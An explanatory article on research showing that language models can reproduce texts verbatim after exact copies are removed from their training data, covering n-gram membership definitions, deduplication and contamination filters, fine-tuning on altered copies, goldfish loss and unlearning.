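# Language models that complete text removed from their training data

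## What counts as being in the training data

A language model can reproduce a passage word for word even when its training data contains no run of words of a chosen length from that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed this in two ways in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They deleted texts that a model had memorized from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. When they removed only exact matches, the new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted texts. They also fine-tuned existing models (trained them a little further) on altered copies of a target text that shared no run of the chosen length with it, and the models then produced the target.

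Ken Ziyu Liu, the first author, did the work during an internship at Google DeepMind. Four of his coauthors were at Google (Christopher A. Choquette-Choo, Matthew Jagielski, Peter Kairouz and Nicolas Papernot) and two at Stanford University (Sanmi Koyejo and Percy Liang). They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in March 2025 and presented it that July as a spotlight at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). How to interpret the result depends on what counts as being "in" the training data, and there is more than one reasonable definition.

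### Tokens, n-grams and membership

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible next token is after any stretch of text. A token is the unit of text the model processes, either a word or part of a word. Developers train the model by adjusting it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. To generate text, the model picks one token, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Some ways of picking the token involve chance. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt leads to the same continuation.

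An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. If every word is one token, "the cat sat on the mat" contains four 3-grams, from "the cat sat" to "on the mat". In Definition 3.1, Liu and colleagues call a text *x* an n-gram member of a dataset *D*, for a specified n, if *x* shares at least one n-gram with any text in *D*. Otherwise, *x* is an n-gram non-member.

More texts count as members when n is smaller. Two texts that share a run of 20 tokens also share every run of 10 inside it, so any member at n = 20 is also a member at n = 10, but the reverse isn't always true. At n = 5, a text can qualify just by sharing a stock phrase with the training data. When n equals the text's full length, the text qualifies only if the training data contains a complete copy of it.

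Suppose a text is 50 tokens long, and the only similar text in the training data is a copy with a different token 26. The longest run the two share is tokens 1 to 25, so the original is a member for every n up to 25 and a non-member for every larger n.

| n | n-grams in the original | of these, also in the copy | Member? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46 | 41 | yes |
| 10 | 41 | 31 | yes |
| 20 | 31 | 11 | yes |
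| 25 | 26 | 1 | yes |
| 26 | 25 | 0 | no |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | no |

The switch at n = 26 depends on the position of the changed token, not on how much of the text was available to the model, which is 49 of 50 tokens in every row. If token 50 had been changed instead, the original would have remained a member up to n = 49. If tokens 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 had all been changed, it would be a non-member at n = 10, although nine tenths of the text would still be there in the right order.

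Liu and colleagues count a text as a member if it shares at least one n-gram with the training data, whereas most approximate definitions require many. Their rule errs toward membership, so at any given n, their non-members have passed a fairly demanding check. But the check only detects unbroken runs, so the 50-token example counts as a non-member at n = 26 even though the data contains a nearly complete copy of it.

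### Near-duplicates

The copy in the example is a near-duplicate, a text that differs from another in only a few tokens. Near-duplicates are common on the web, where the same product description appears with different product names and the same quotation appears with a comma moved. They matter here because a model can memorize a text from the overlapping fragments of slightly different copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted artificial "trap" texts in a model's training data and then measured how well the original version of each trap could be detected from the model's behavior. The score, AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. With ten copies of each trap, replacing four tokens in the copies lowered the average score only from 0.90 to 0.87.

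*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls near-duplicates "functionally members" and defines membership by distance. The definition uses a measure of distance between texts of equal length and a tolerance ε. A text is a member if the training data contain any sequence of that length within ε of it. At ε = 0, this is the ordinary verbatim definition. If the distance is the number of tokens that differ, the 50-token text is a member once ε reaches 1. Researchers still have to choose ε, just as they have to choose n, but a single edit no longer counts for more in the middle of a text than at its end.

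Paraphrases and translations can keep the whole content of a text while sharing hardly any tokens with it, so even a search that tolerates small differences does not catch them.

### Why developers match n-grams, and where

The main attraction of exact search is that it takes relatively little computation. In the slides for his ICML talk, *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) considers embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text means, but rejects them because they would take too much computation for trillions of tokens. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of internet text for exact search in 50 days on one computer with 128 virtual processors. Counting how often a short string occurs in any of the collections they indexed then takes less than half a second.

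Before training, developers use n-gram matching to remove repeated passages, which is called deduplication. Some tools find exact repeats with a suffix array, an index of every position in the data sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Others use MinHash, which estimates how many n-grams two documents share by comparing small fingerprints of each. Liu and colleagues point out that MinHash still relies on n-gram overlap, even though it is meant to find approximate matches.

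The same technique serves to check for benchmark contamination. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and a model that trained on the questions will score better than it deserves. OpenAI checked GPT-4 for shared strings of 50 characters, and Meta checked Llama 3 for shared runs of 8 tokens. Newer reports describe more elaborate rules built from the same parts:

- The Allen Institute for AI wrote a tool called decon for *Olmo 3* (2025). It samples n-grams from each training document at regular intervals and looks them up among the n-grams of the benchmarks. When one matches, the tool checks the neighboring n-grams on both sides, and the developers remove the document if enough of those match too.
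- The team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence behind *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, adapted decon and looks for matching runs of 8 tokens in benchmark questions. It extends each match token by token, gives rare n-grams more weight and deletes the whole document if the overlap scores 0.85 or higher. By the time of the report it had removed 88,625 documents.
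- Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), describes comparing runs of 20 tokens for longer test items and dropping any document with more than 40% overlap. The company's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) refers readers back to that description.

All three ask for more than one shared n-gram, so they are more lenient than Definition 3.1 at the same n. The 50-token example shows how much more. A document consisting only of the altered copy shares 11 of 31 20-grams with the original, or 35%, and would survive a 40% threshold despite differing in one token. (Anthropic applies its rule to longer texts, where one changed token matters far less.)

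The K2-Horizon team writes that its search will not find a paraphrased or translated question. Anthropic found that rephrased questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, had stayed in its training data despite the filters. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) used text embeddings to search the Olmo 3 training data and found texts with equivalent content for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark.

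Developers also use such matches when they report train-test overlap, the extent to which a model was trained on the data used to test it. Outsiders seldom have access to the training data, so the public mostly has to take these statistics on trust. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 models and found that developers had reported overlap for only 9. An overlap figure also depends on how a match is defined.

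### The completion test

Someone without the training data can still run a completion test on the model. The tester splits a known text *x* into a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*, gives the model *p*, and compares its output with *s*. Liu and colleagues call *x* exactly completed if the model, under greedy decoding, outputs *s* token for token. They split *x* into equal halves, so for a 50-token text the model gets 25 tokens and must produce the other 25.

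That is strict, and a reader would hardly care about one misplaced comma. So they also define a looser version based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Divide that number by the length of the longer sequence. The output is an *r*-similar completion if the result is at most 1 − *r*:

lev(M(*p*), *s*) / max(|M(*p*)|, |*s*|) ≤ 1 − *r*

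Here M(*p*) is the model's output, lev is the edit distance and the vertical bars mean length. With *r* = 0.9 and a 25-token suffix, an output with two wrong tokens passes (2/25 = 0.08) and one with three fails (3/25 = 0.12). Another variant ignores capitalization.

### Completion, extraction and memorization

Saying that a model completes a text describes only its output, not where the text came from. Liu and colleagues call a text extracted when the model completes it and someone also shows that it was in the training data. Whether a completion counts as an extraction can therefore depend on the choice of n. If a model completes the 50-token text above, it has extracted a member at n = 25 and completed a non-member at n = 26, even though the model, its data and its output are the same.

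Memorization concerns what the model has stored. Cooper and colleagues loosely describe it as the model giving a training text unusually high probability, a sign that the model encodes information about that text. A model may have memorized a text even if no prompt reliably brings it out. It can also produce a text it hasn't memorized, for example when the prompt contains the text and asks the model to repeat it. When Cooper and colleagues tried this on 3,000 passages from the training data and 3,000 from outside it, the model repeated both sets at equal rates. They therefore set a stricter standard for extraction than Liu and colleagues do, requiring the model to produce the text with a probability too high for general predictability to explain.

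Predictable text also weakens the intuition behind the completion test, which is that a long, specific text is too unlikely to come out by chance, so a model that produces it must have trained on it. Rough arithmetic shows why people find this convincing. If a model's top choice for the next token in a text it never trained on is right half the time, and each token is independent of the others, the chance of getting 25 tokens right in a row is 1 in 2²⁵, or about 1 in 34 million. But if the text is a legal notice or a numbered list, and the top choice is right nine times in ten, the chance rises to about 7%. The argument therefore needs a text whose next words are hard to guess, not just a long one.

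Even for a hard text, "had it in training" could mean a complete copy, a near-duplicate, or scattered pieces. A completion test checks for membership using only the model, so it cannot tell these apart. Definition 3.1 defines membership, and applying it requires the dataset. Liu illustrates the difference with a writer who tests a model by prompting it with the first half of his article and gets back the second half word for word. If a court then orders the developer to hand over 10 trillion tokens of training data, the writer needs a definition to decide what to search for and what would count as finding it.

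Membership inference means deciding from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. The completion test is one of many methods for doing this, and their reliability varies. The test can disagree with the definition in either direction. Models fail to complete a great deal of text that is certainly in their training data, so a failed test is no evidence that a text was absent, as Cooper and colleagues stress. Liu and colleagues looked for the opposite case, in which the model completes a text but a search of the data, at the stated n, finds no match.

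## Removing memorized texts and training again

Researchers need full control of a model's training data to find texts that the model completes even though they are missing from that data. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their own models, first on the full data and then again without the memorized texts.

### How the experiment worked

The base model has the same design as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Liu and colleagues trained it on 33.6 billion tokens sampled at random from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They built four sizes, from 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most of the detailed results are for the version with 1.6 billion parameters (1.6B), which is as large as the biggest GPT-2.

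They then ran the completion test on the first 50 tokens of every document in the data, using the first 25 as the prompt. They listed every opening that the model completed exactly as a memorized text. The list for the 1.6B model had 151,598 texts. It doesn't include text the model had memorized from the middle of a document.

To delete the listed texts, the researchers treated the dataset as one long string, slid a 50-token window along it, and deleted the text in the window whenever it shared an n-gram with a listed text. At n = 50, the filter deletes only complete copies. At n = 20, 10 or 5, a shorter match is enough, so the filter also deletes many near-duplicates, along with unrelated passages that contain the same phrase.

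Finally, Liu and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and gave it the same 151,598 prompts. Researchers treat retraining as the standard for unlearning because the new model has never processed the deleted passages. If the new model still completes a deleted text word for word, Liu and colleagues call that text a lingering sequence.

### How many texts lingered

These are the results for the 1.6B model:

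| Filter | Training tokens kept | Texts still completed | Share of the 151,598 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (n = 50) | 99.95% | 60,742 | 40.1% |
| n = 20 | 99.4% | 12,066 | 8.0% |
| n = 10 | 98.4% | 3,923 | 2.6% |
| n = 5 | 69% | 1,652 | 1.1% |

Deleting every complete copy of a text stopped the new model from completing it in only three cases out of five. Stricter filters stop many more completions, but they remove much more data for each additional one. Moving from the exact filter to n = 20 removes roughly another 190 million tokens and stops 48,676 more completions, or about 4,000 tokens for each. Moving from n = 10 to n = 5 removes almost 10 billion more tokens and stops only 2,271 more completions, or over 4 million tokens for each. The listed texts contain up to 7 million different 5-grams, many of which must be ordinary phrases that appear all over the web.

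The loss of data also makes the last row harder to interpret, because that model learned from a much smaller selection of text than the others did. Some of the drop from 2.6% to 1.1% may come from this overall reduction and not from the removal of passages related to the listed texts.

With the exact filter, the share was 48% for the smallest model and 40% or 41% for the other three. Liu and colleagues give 40% as the upper end, which is slightly too low for their smallest model. Larger models memorize more, so the list of memorized texts grew from 76,648 for the smallest model to 175,813 for the largest. The number of lingering sequences therefore roughly doubled, from about 37,000 to 72,000, even though the share fell a little. At n = 5, the share fell steadily with size, from 1.8% to 1.0%. All four models are far smaller than current commercial ones, so these trends are weak evidence about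 what would happen at that scale.

### What kind of text lingers

Liu and colleagues printed about 20 randomly chosen lingering sequences for each filter. Most of those for the exact filter come from websites that fill in the same template thousands of times. Examples include a plant catalog's entry for bleeding heart, a question about where the Ragsdale family came from, and a description of the moon on 29 March 2051. Others are stock definitions of dyslexia and the Internet of Things, the sort of text that websites copy from one another.

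The n = 20 sample still includes the clause that makes the US Constitution "the supreme Law of the Land", although the filter had deleted every passage that shared 20 consecutive tokens with that text. Presumably the model pieced the clause together from shorter quotations, or from copies with different capitals and punctuation.

At n = 5, almost all the remaining completions are counting, alphabets or repetition. The model continues the ten times table, a row of dashes, the letters from I to R, and a repeating heading. A few cases also need some knowledge. Given George Washington's term of office and the start of John Adams's, the model continues with Thomas Jefferson and James Madison and gets the years right. The prompt supplies the format, but the model must have learned the names and dates from text laid out differently.

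To measure this shift toward patterns, Liu and colleagues used three rough indicators:

- the share of lingering sequences that GPT-2 XL, the largest original GPT-2, also completes, although OpenAI trained it on other data
- the share that another model completes after training on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu
- the share that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, classifies as simple patterns

All three rise as the filter gets stricter. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three separates memorization from generalization perfectly, and the sample cases they gave Gemini show why. GPT-2 XL correctly continues a well-known internet text with scrambled letters, which begins "Aoccdrnig to a rscheearch at Cmabrigde Uinervtisy", though hardly anyone could guess those misspellings without having seen them. Yet it fails to continue an alphabetical list of US states, which they count as a pattern.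 The separate part of FineWeb-Edu has a similar problem, since a widely copied text is likely to appear there too.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found no lingering sequence that they would call "creative generalization", meaning one that goes beyond reconstructing similar texts or continuing a recognizable pattern. The poster for the same work, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Weren't Explicitly Trained On*, describes this as "no magical creativity". The finding fits everything they examined closely, but it rests on samples and rough indicators, so it doesn't rule out a few stranger cases among the 60,742 texts that survived the exact filter.

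### Neighbors of the deleted texts

To see where lingering sequences come from, Liu and colleagues picked six at random, two each from the exact, n = 20 and n = 10 filters. They slid a window through the training data and calculated its edit distance from each sequence at every position, which took too much computation to repeat for more sequences. All six had neighbors in the data, which they defined as passages less than 20 tokens away in edit distance.

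One of the six, from the exact filter, quotes the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Liu and colleagues show two of its neighbors:

| Passage | Lead-in | The trial | The jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted text | "The Sixth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution reads" | "a speedy and public trial" | "of the State and district wherein" |
| Neighbor 1 | "The 6th Amendment Right to Trial by Jury Clause reads like this" | "a... trial" | "of the State and district where in" |
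| Neighbor 2 | "Amendment VI" | "a speedy and public trial" | "of the state and district wherein" |

The exact filter removes only text that matches all 50 tokens, including the lead-in. A website's copy of the amendment with a different lead-in therefore stays in the training data, and the new model can learn the wording from it. Neighbor 2 also lacks a comma after "prosecutions" and has a small "s" in "state", so the longest run it shares with the deleted text is 18 words and a comma, or 19 tokens if each counts as one. The n = 20 filter would narrowly miss this copy too, although a reader would call it the same text. Under the distance-based definition of Cooper and colleagues, with a modest tolerance, the amendment is still in the training data.

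The other five are templates or lists:

- An advertisement for custom essays has neighbors that differ only in the essay topic.
- A word-game page about "amp" has neighbors about "locum" and "dona".
- A page of links about Kulin Brahmins has neighbors about Sufi texts and the creation of Adam.
- The contents list of a 2005 mathematics competition, which runs from Problem 1 to Problem 9, has a neighbor that counts articles instead.
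- A table giving the area of Raymond, Mississippi, has neighbors with the same layout but different places and numbers.

In these cases the new model has to take the topic or number from the prompt and put it in the right place in the template. This modest generalization is enough to produce a 25-token sequence that doesn't appear verbatim in the data.

An edit distance of 19 allows more than a third of a 50-token text to differ, so some of these neighbors are much looser matches than the word "near-duplicate" suggests. None of the six came from the n = 5 filter. Liu and colleagues searched only for neighbors of texts that lingered. Deleted texts that the new model failed to complete may have neighbors too, perhaps fewer or more distant ones. Without that comparison, the search shows that neighbors can explain lingering sequences, but not how well they predict which texts will linger.

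### Repeated runs, near misses and longer texts

Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the 1.6B model five times on each filtered dataset except the one for n = 5, which they used only once because of the cost. With the exact filter, the share of lingering sequences averaged 41.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

Which texts lingered varied much more from run to run. Only 34,185, or 22.5% of the list, lingered in all five runs, a little over half the number that lingered in a typical run. At n = 10, about two thirds of the lingering sequences did so in every run, which makes sense if most are patterns that any such model learns.

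This variation affects how to interpret the 40%. The list contains texts that one base model happened to complete exactly, and a second base model trained on the same complete data would probably miss some of them. Of the texts that lingered in the first run with the exact filter, only 82% lingered again in the second, although both models had trained on the same data. The deletion therefore probably caused only part of the fall from 100% to 40%. Liu and colleagues did not train a second base model, so it is unknown how much of the fall came from chance.

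The exact completion test also counts a text as gone if the new model gets a single token wrong. With the exact filter, allowing near misses raises the share of completed texts considerably, to 54% within 5 tokens of the original and 61% within 10. The 5-token figure is more informative, because 10 wrong tokens is a lot in a 25-token completion. With the strictest filter, n = 5, even allowing 10 wrong tokens raises the share only from 1.1% to 2.2%, so this filter prevents most near misses as well.

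Longer texts gave similar results. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100-token openings, giving the model 50 tokens and asking for the next 50. The 1.6B model had memorized 88,803 of these. After an exact filter, which now required a match of 100 tokens, the new model still completed 43%. The share was 14% at n = 50, 2.2% at n = 20 and 0.8% at n = 10. (These figures come from the table of near misses. Another table repeats the percentages for 50-token texts under the 100-token heading, and the error remains in the version that Liu and colleagues published in the conference proceedings.)

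### A replication with a different model

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-filter experiment with a newer model and more data. Their main aim was to save computation by running ten unrelated experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens. Apart from the changes the experiments required, they used the same random starting values as the original model and the same data in the same order.

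To find memorized texts, Bordt and Pawelczyk used a copy of the original model saved at step 90,000, which corresponds to nine tenths of their own 100,000-step run. They looked for documents whose first 25 tokens led it to produce the next 25 exactly, and found many, especially software licenses and other boilerplate. They sampled 1,000 of these texts and removed every exact copy from the training data. To do this, they replaced the whole training sequence around each copy with unused text from the same source, whereas Liu and colleagues had cut out the matching window. They also checked that none of the other nine experiments put an exact copy back.

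The new model completed 74.4% of the removed texts. This confirms, with a different model and dataset, that deleting exact copies often fails to prevent completion. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not try n = 20, 10 or 5, so they did not test whether the sharp fall that Liu and colleagues found with stricter filters would recur.

They also tested both models repeatedly during training. The original model completed a substantial share of the 1,000 texts throughout, but its share was highest at step 90,000, the step at which they had selected the texts. So even a model trained on all the texts completes fewer of them at other steps. The same selection effect makes the 40% hard to interpret.

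Bordt and Pawelczyk point out that their rate is higher than 40% but don't explain why. One likely reason is the choice of texts. To remove 1,000 texts, they replaced 1.1 billion tokens, or 1.1 million per text. A training sequence is a few thousand tokens long, so the average text must have appeared in hundreds of sequences. Liu and colleagues' exact filter removed about 17 million tokens for 151,598 texts, or roughly two copies of each. Boilerplate that appears hundreds of times is likely to have many near-duplicates, such as the same license with a different copyright year, and an exact filter doesn't remove those.

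The number of deletions probably matters as well. Liu and colleagues deleted every opening that their test had identified, including memorized variants of the same template. Bordt and Pawelczyk deleted only a sample of what their model had memorized, so the data still contained many texts that closely resembled the 1,000 texts.

Their model also trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, against 21 for the 1.6B model, which gave it more chances to learn from the remaining variants. Because it shared its starting values and data order with the original, it was also more likely to complete the same texts. All of these differences would raise the rate, but since they occurred together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

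## Altered copies, data filters and unlearning

The near-duplicates behind the lingering sequences arose by accident, as websites copied one another and filled in templates. Liu and colleagues also tested whether someone could produce the same effect on purpose. They took a text that a model had almost certainly never trained on, created up to 2,000 altered copies, and fine-tuned the model on those copies alone. The model could then complete the original in many cases.

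### How the models learned from the copies

The models came from two open families, Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, and had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. The three main target texts were part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, a post about tokenization by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and part of a Google blog post about its quantum chip Willow. Each was about 1,000 characters long, or roughly 250 tokens.

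Liu and colleagues altered the texts in three ways and also tried a combination of the last two:

- **Excerpts:** each copy contains one short run from the target, and random tokens fill the rest.
- **Token replacement:** each copy keeps the target in order, but random tokens take the place of some of the originals.
- **Case changes:** letters switch at random between capital and small.

Token replacement works because the errors differ from copy to copy while the correct tokens recur. If half the tokens in each of 2,000 copies are random, the correct 40th token still appears in about 1,000 copies. The other 1,000 have wrong tokens in that position, but random draws from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens hardly ever repeat, so no single wrong token appears nearly as often as the correct one. Greedy decoding outputs the correct token as long as it is the most probable one. Liu and colleagues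 compare the process to a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore clean data from damaged versions.

Case changes also change the tokens, because a tokenizer turns "string" and "sTRIng" into different sequences. In an example from the paper, random case changes turn a nine-token sentence into 13 tokens, and only four of the original tokens remain. The spelling still recurs, and the models presumably learned in earlier training that the two forms are the same word.

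### Which alterations worked

Token replacement was the most effective. Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, completed the Karpathy post after training on copies in which half the tokens were random. Case changes generally worked too, although Liu and colleagues ignored case when they scored the output. (In one example that combines case changes with replacement, the model continues the Willow post in capitals, because most small letters in its training copies had become capitals.)

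Excerpts of 25 tokens mostly did not work, and excerpts of 100 tokens worked for only some models. With a 25-token excerpt, nine tenths of each copy is random filler, so the model has much less to learn from.

Larger models generally did better with the same kind of copies. Most settings needed fewer than 1,000 copies, which is only about 30 training updates at 32 copies per update.

"Verbatim" is a little too strong for some of these results. Liu and colleagues counted a completion as successful if it was more than 90% similar to the target, character by character, so almost 50 characters could differ in a 500-character continuation.

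They also tried three more texts, with similar results. One, a *New York Times* article about Apple, dates from 2012, so the models may already have trained on it. The evidence comes from a handful of texts, but token replacement and case changes worked on quite different kinds of text.

### Do the copies really avoid the text?

Liu and colleagues write that a model can complete a target that its training data does not contain "for any reasonable choice of n". How far this is true depends on how the text was altered.

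This is not true for excerpts. A 100-token excerpt makes the target an n-gram member for every n up to 100, and developers search for much shorter runs of tokens. With 25-token excerpts, the target is a non-member for n of 26 or more, but the models mostly failed with these excerpts.

One version of token replacement works at fixed intervals. If every fourth token is random, no copy contains a correct run of more than three tokens, so the target is a non-member at n = 4 and above. The other version replaces each token with a fixed probability and produced the main results, including the success of the 0.5B model. When that probability is 1/2, about a quarter of the pairs of neighboring tokens survive in each copy, although Liu and colleagues write that this version avoids overlap almost as surely as fixed intervals do.

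The paper reports little or no overlap from n = 6 upward, but it measures one copy at a time. Under Definition 3.1, membership depends on whether the target shares an n-gram with any text in the dataset. The paper gives no figure for the whole set, but it can be calculated. A given run of 10 tokens survives in one copy with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so it should survive about twice in 2,000 copies. The target has 241 such runs, so the set should contain about 470 intact ones, and the target is certainly a 10-gram member.

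The same arithmetic for other values of n, with 2,000 copies of a 250-token text and half the tokens replaced, gives:

| n | Average number of copies in which a given run survives | Chance that the target is an n-gram member |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.5 | almost 100% |
| 10 | 2 | almost 100% |
| 15 | 0.06 | over 99% |
| 20 | 0.002 | about 20% |
| 25 | 0.00006 | under 1% |

The claim therefore holds for this version only when n is about 20 or more. When the probability of replacement is 1/4, longer runs survive, and the set will probably contain an intact run of 40 tokens. The fixed-interval version guarantees non-membership at small n, but Liu and colleagues don't report a comparison of how well models learn the text from the two versions.

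Case changes come closest to the claim. A run of eight tokens contains about 30 letters, and if each letter's case changes with probability 1/2, the run stays unchanged in about one copy in a billion. But if case doesn't matter when judging the output, it shouldn't matter when searching the data either. A filter that converts all text to lowercase before matching would find the complete target in every copy.

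Developers' filters could still miss the copies with replaced tokens, because these filters usually judge each document separately and require more than one match. A single unchanged run of 10 tokens in a document of 250 would seldom be enough.

The set does also contain the text in a plain sense, because anyone could recover it by lining up the copies and taking the most common token at each position. Liu and colleagues accept that the copies carry information about the target, since nobody could have made them without having it. They conclude that the problem is less with n-grams as a measure of similarity than with a definition that leaves out what went into constructing the data. A definition based on the whole dataset, rather than on comparing the target with one text at a time, would at least reflect what the copies contain in combination.

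### How much an altered copy adds

The fine-tuning experiment shows that a model can learn a text from altered copies, but it doesn't measure how much each copy contributes. Igor Shilov, Matthieu Meeus and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye of Imperial College London measured this in the latest version of *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, published in *Nature Communications* in January 2026.

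They generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens and tossed a coin to decide whether to include each one. They added each included passage and nine altered copies of it to a collection of books. They then trained existing models further on the books and tested how well a membership inference attack could tell the included passages from the others. Finally, they repeated the experiment with exact copies and calculated how many exact copies had the same effect as the altered ones. The score, ρ, is 1 if an altered copy adds as much to memorization as an exact copy and 0 if it adds nothing.

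These are some of the scores for GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model:

| Altered copy of a 100-token passage | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| One random token inserted after every token | 0.21 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

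A score of 0.19 means that about five copies with half their tokens replaced have the same effect as one exact copy, which helps explain how 2,000 of them could be enough. The score of 0.21 is more surprising because those copies never have two correct tokens side by side. It suggests that a model could also learn a text from copies altered at fixed intervals.

However, the training data always included the exact passage once, so ρ measures how much near-duplicates add to that copy. Liu and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the model trains only on altered copies.

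The wording mattered far more than the meaning. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible alternatives gave a score of 0.65, and replacing them with random tokens still gave 0.54. The paraphrases scored higher when they shared more four-token runs with the original. The models were small and briefly trained, and the researchers note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

### A training method with the same weakness

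In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) proposed a training method called "goldfish loss" to prevent memorization. It leaves some tokens, for example one in four, out of the calculation that adjusts the model. The model still reads these tokens, but it doesn't learn to predict them. When it later generates the passage, it has to guess each omitted token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of its output diverge from the original.

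Slight uncertainty about individual tokens can make a long verbatim copy unlikely. In an illustration from the paper, a model that predicts every token of a memorized passage with probability 0.999 reproduces 256 tokens in a row 77% of the time. If it has to guess a third of them with probability 0.95, it succeeds only 1% of the time. In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss.

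This only works if the gaps fall in the same places each time the passage appears. If two versions of a passage each skip a quarter of the tokens independently, only one token in sixteen stays hidden in both. Hans and colleagues therefore used the preceding tokens to determine whether to skip the next one, so that identical passages get identical gaps. They warned that near-duplicates could still get different gaps and leak the text.

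Liu and colleagues present their token replacement experiment as a counterexample to the goldfish loss, because their models reconstructed a text whose gaps moved from copy to copy. The models' task was harder in one respect, since the random tokens also disrupted the text they read. But the experiment doesn't show that the goldfish loss fails when the gaps are in the same place in every copy.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models trained on 15 trillion tokens of text with the goldfish loss. To test for memorization, the developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, into the training data up to 128 times each. On average, the models reproduced these passages no better than Gutenberg texts they had not trained on.

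The model reproduced only 22 of the 10,672 test passages largely intact. All of them were from famous works that also appear all over the web, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web versions differ unintentionally, with line breaks in different places or an extra space at the start. In *Apertus*, the previous 50 tokens determine each gap, so one extra line break can move the gaps in the next 50 tokens, and the model learns from one version the tokens that fall in another version's gaps.

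### What data filters miss

Deduplication has the same difficulty with near-duplicates. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye searched SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They picked 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times and looked for near-duplicates in a 5% sample of the data. Scaled to the full dataset, their counts come to about 4,000 near-duplicates per sequence within an edit distance of 14, on top of the exact copies. One source was a series of templated Wikipedia articles about French communes.

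Many developers also delete any repeated run of 50 tokens. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* reports that about 2,500 near-duplicates per sequence would survive this deletion at an edit distance of 20, and that each adds to memorization roughly a third or more of what an exact copy adds. Checks for benchmark contamination use shorter runs, but at n = 20 thousands of looser variants remain. The paper's 100 sequences were unusually repetitive, so these counts are a poor guide to ordinary paragraphs. They matter most for licenses, templates and famous quotations, the same kinds of text that remained after exact filtering.

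Approximate matching catches more but takes much more computation. In *FOLD*, Bore, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared every pair among 3 million web documents, which took five days on a 32-core machine. A standard method that compares only documents with matching fingerprints took two hours and found 92% of the near-duplicates. Ten times as many documents make a hundred times as many pairs, so comparing all pairs among 30 million would take more than a year.

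The standard method also slows down as the collection grows. To avoid this, Bore and colleagues keep a graph that links similar documents and compare each new document only with a small group of likely matches. At 30 million documents, their system is up to eight times faster than earlier ones and finds 94% to 97% of what the standard method finds.

A fast filter still needs a threshold for how similar two documents must be. In the 3-million-document test, a pair counted as near-duplicates if the runs of words they shared made up at least 70% of all the distinct runs in the two. If one word in ten is changed at random, only 59% of five-word runs survive, and the shared runs make up about 42% of the total. Such a copy would stay in the data, although in the Imperial College experiments a copy with one token in ten replaced added more than half as much to memorization as an exact copy.

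Whether a filter needs to match text by meaning as well as by wording depends on its purpose. Paraphrases do little to help a model reproduce a text word for word, but they can inflate its test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on items with the same content as benchmark questions but different wording. At realistic rates of contamination, this could improve scores on other questions from the same benchmark about as much as training on exact duplicates. Items that were only similar to the questions did not produce this gain. Low n-gram overlap therefore doesn't show that a score is free of contamination, and Liu and colleagues recommend that developers also publish other measures.

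### Removing a text and removing a topic

To remove a particular article, a developer has to find its copies and near-duplicates, but its facts remain in other articles. Keeping a model from learning about a dangerous subject therefore requires removing everything that teaches it, however it is worded. Because the two tasks differ, an exact filter's failure to stop verbatim completion is weak evidence about whether topic filtering works.

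In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used topic filtering to remove text relevant to biological weapons from training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The models lacked much of the knowledge that had been filtered out, and they resisted attempts to restore it by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

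### What unlearning can promise

Unlearning methods aim to make a trained model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. The accepted ideal is to retrain the model without those data. However, when Liu and colleagues retrained models after exact filtering, the models still completed about 40% of the deleted texts. Bordt and Pawelczyk's retrained model also completed a substantial share.

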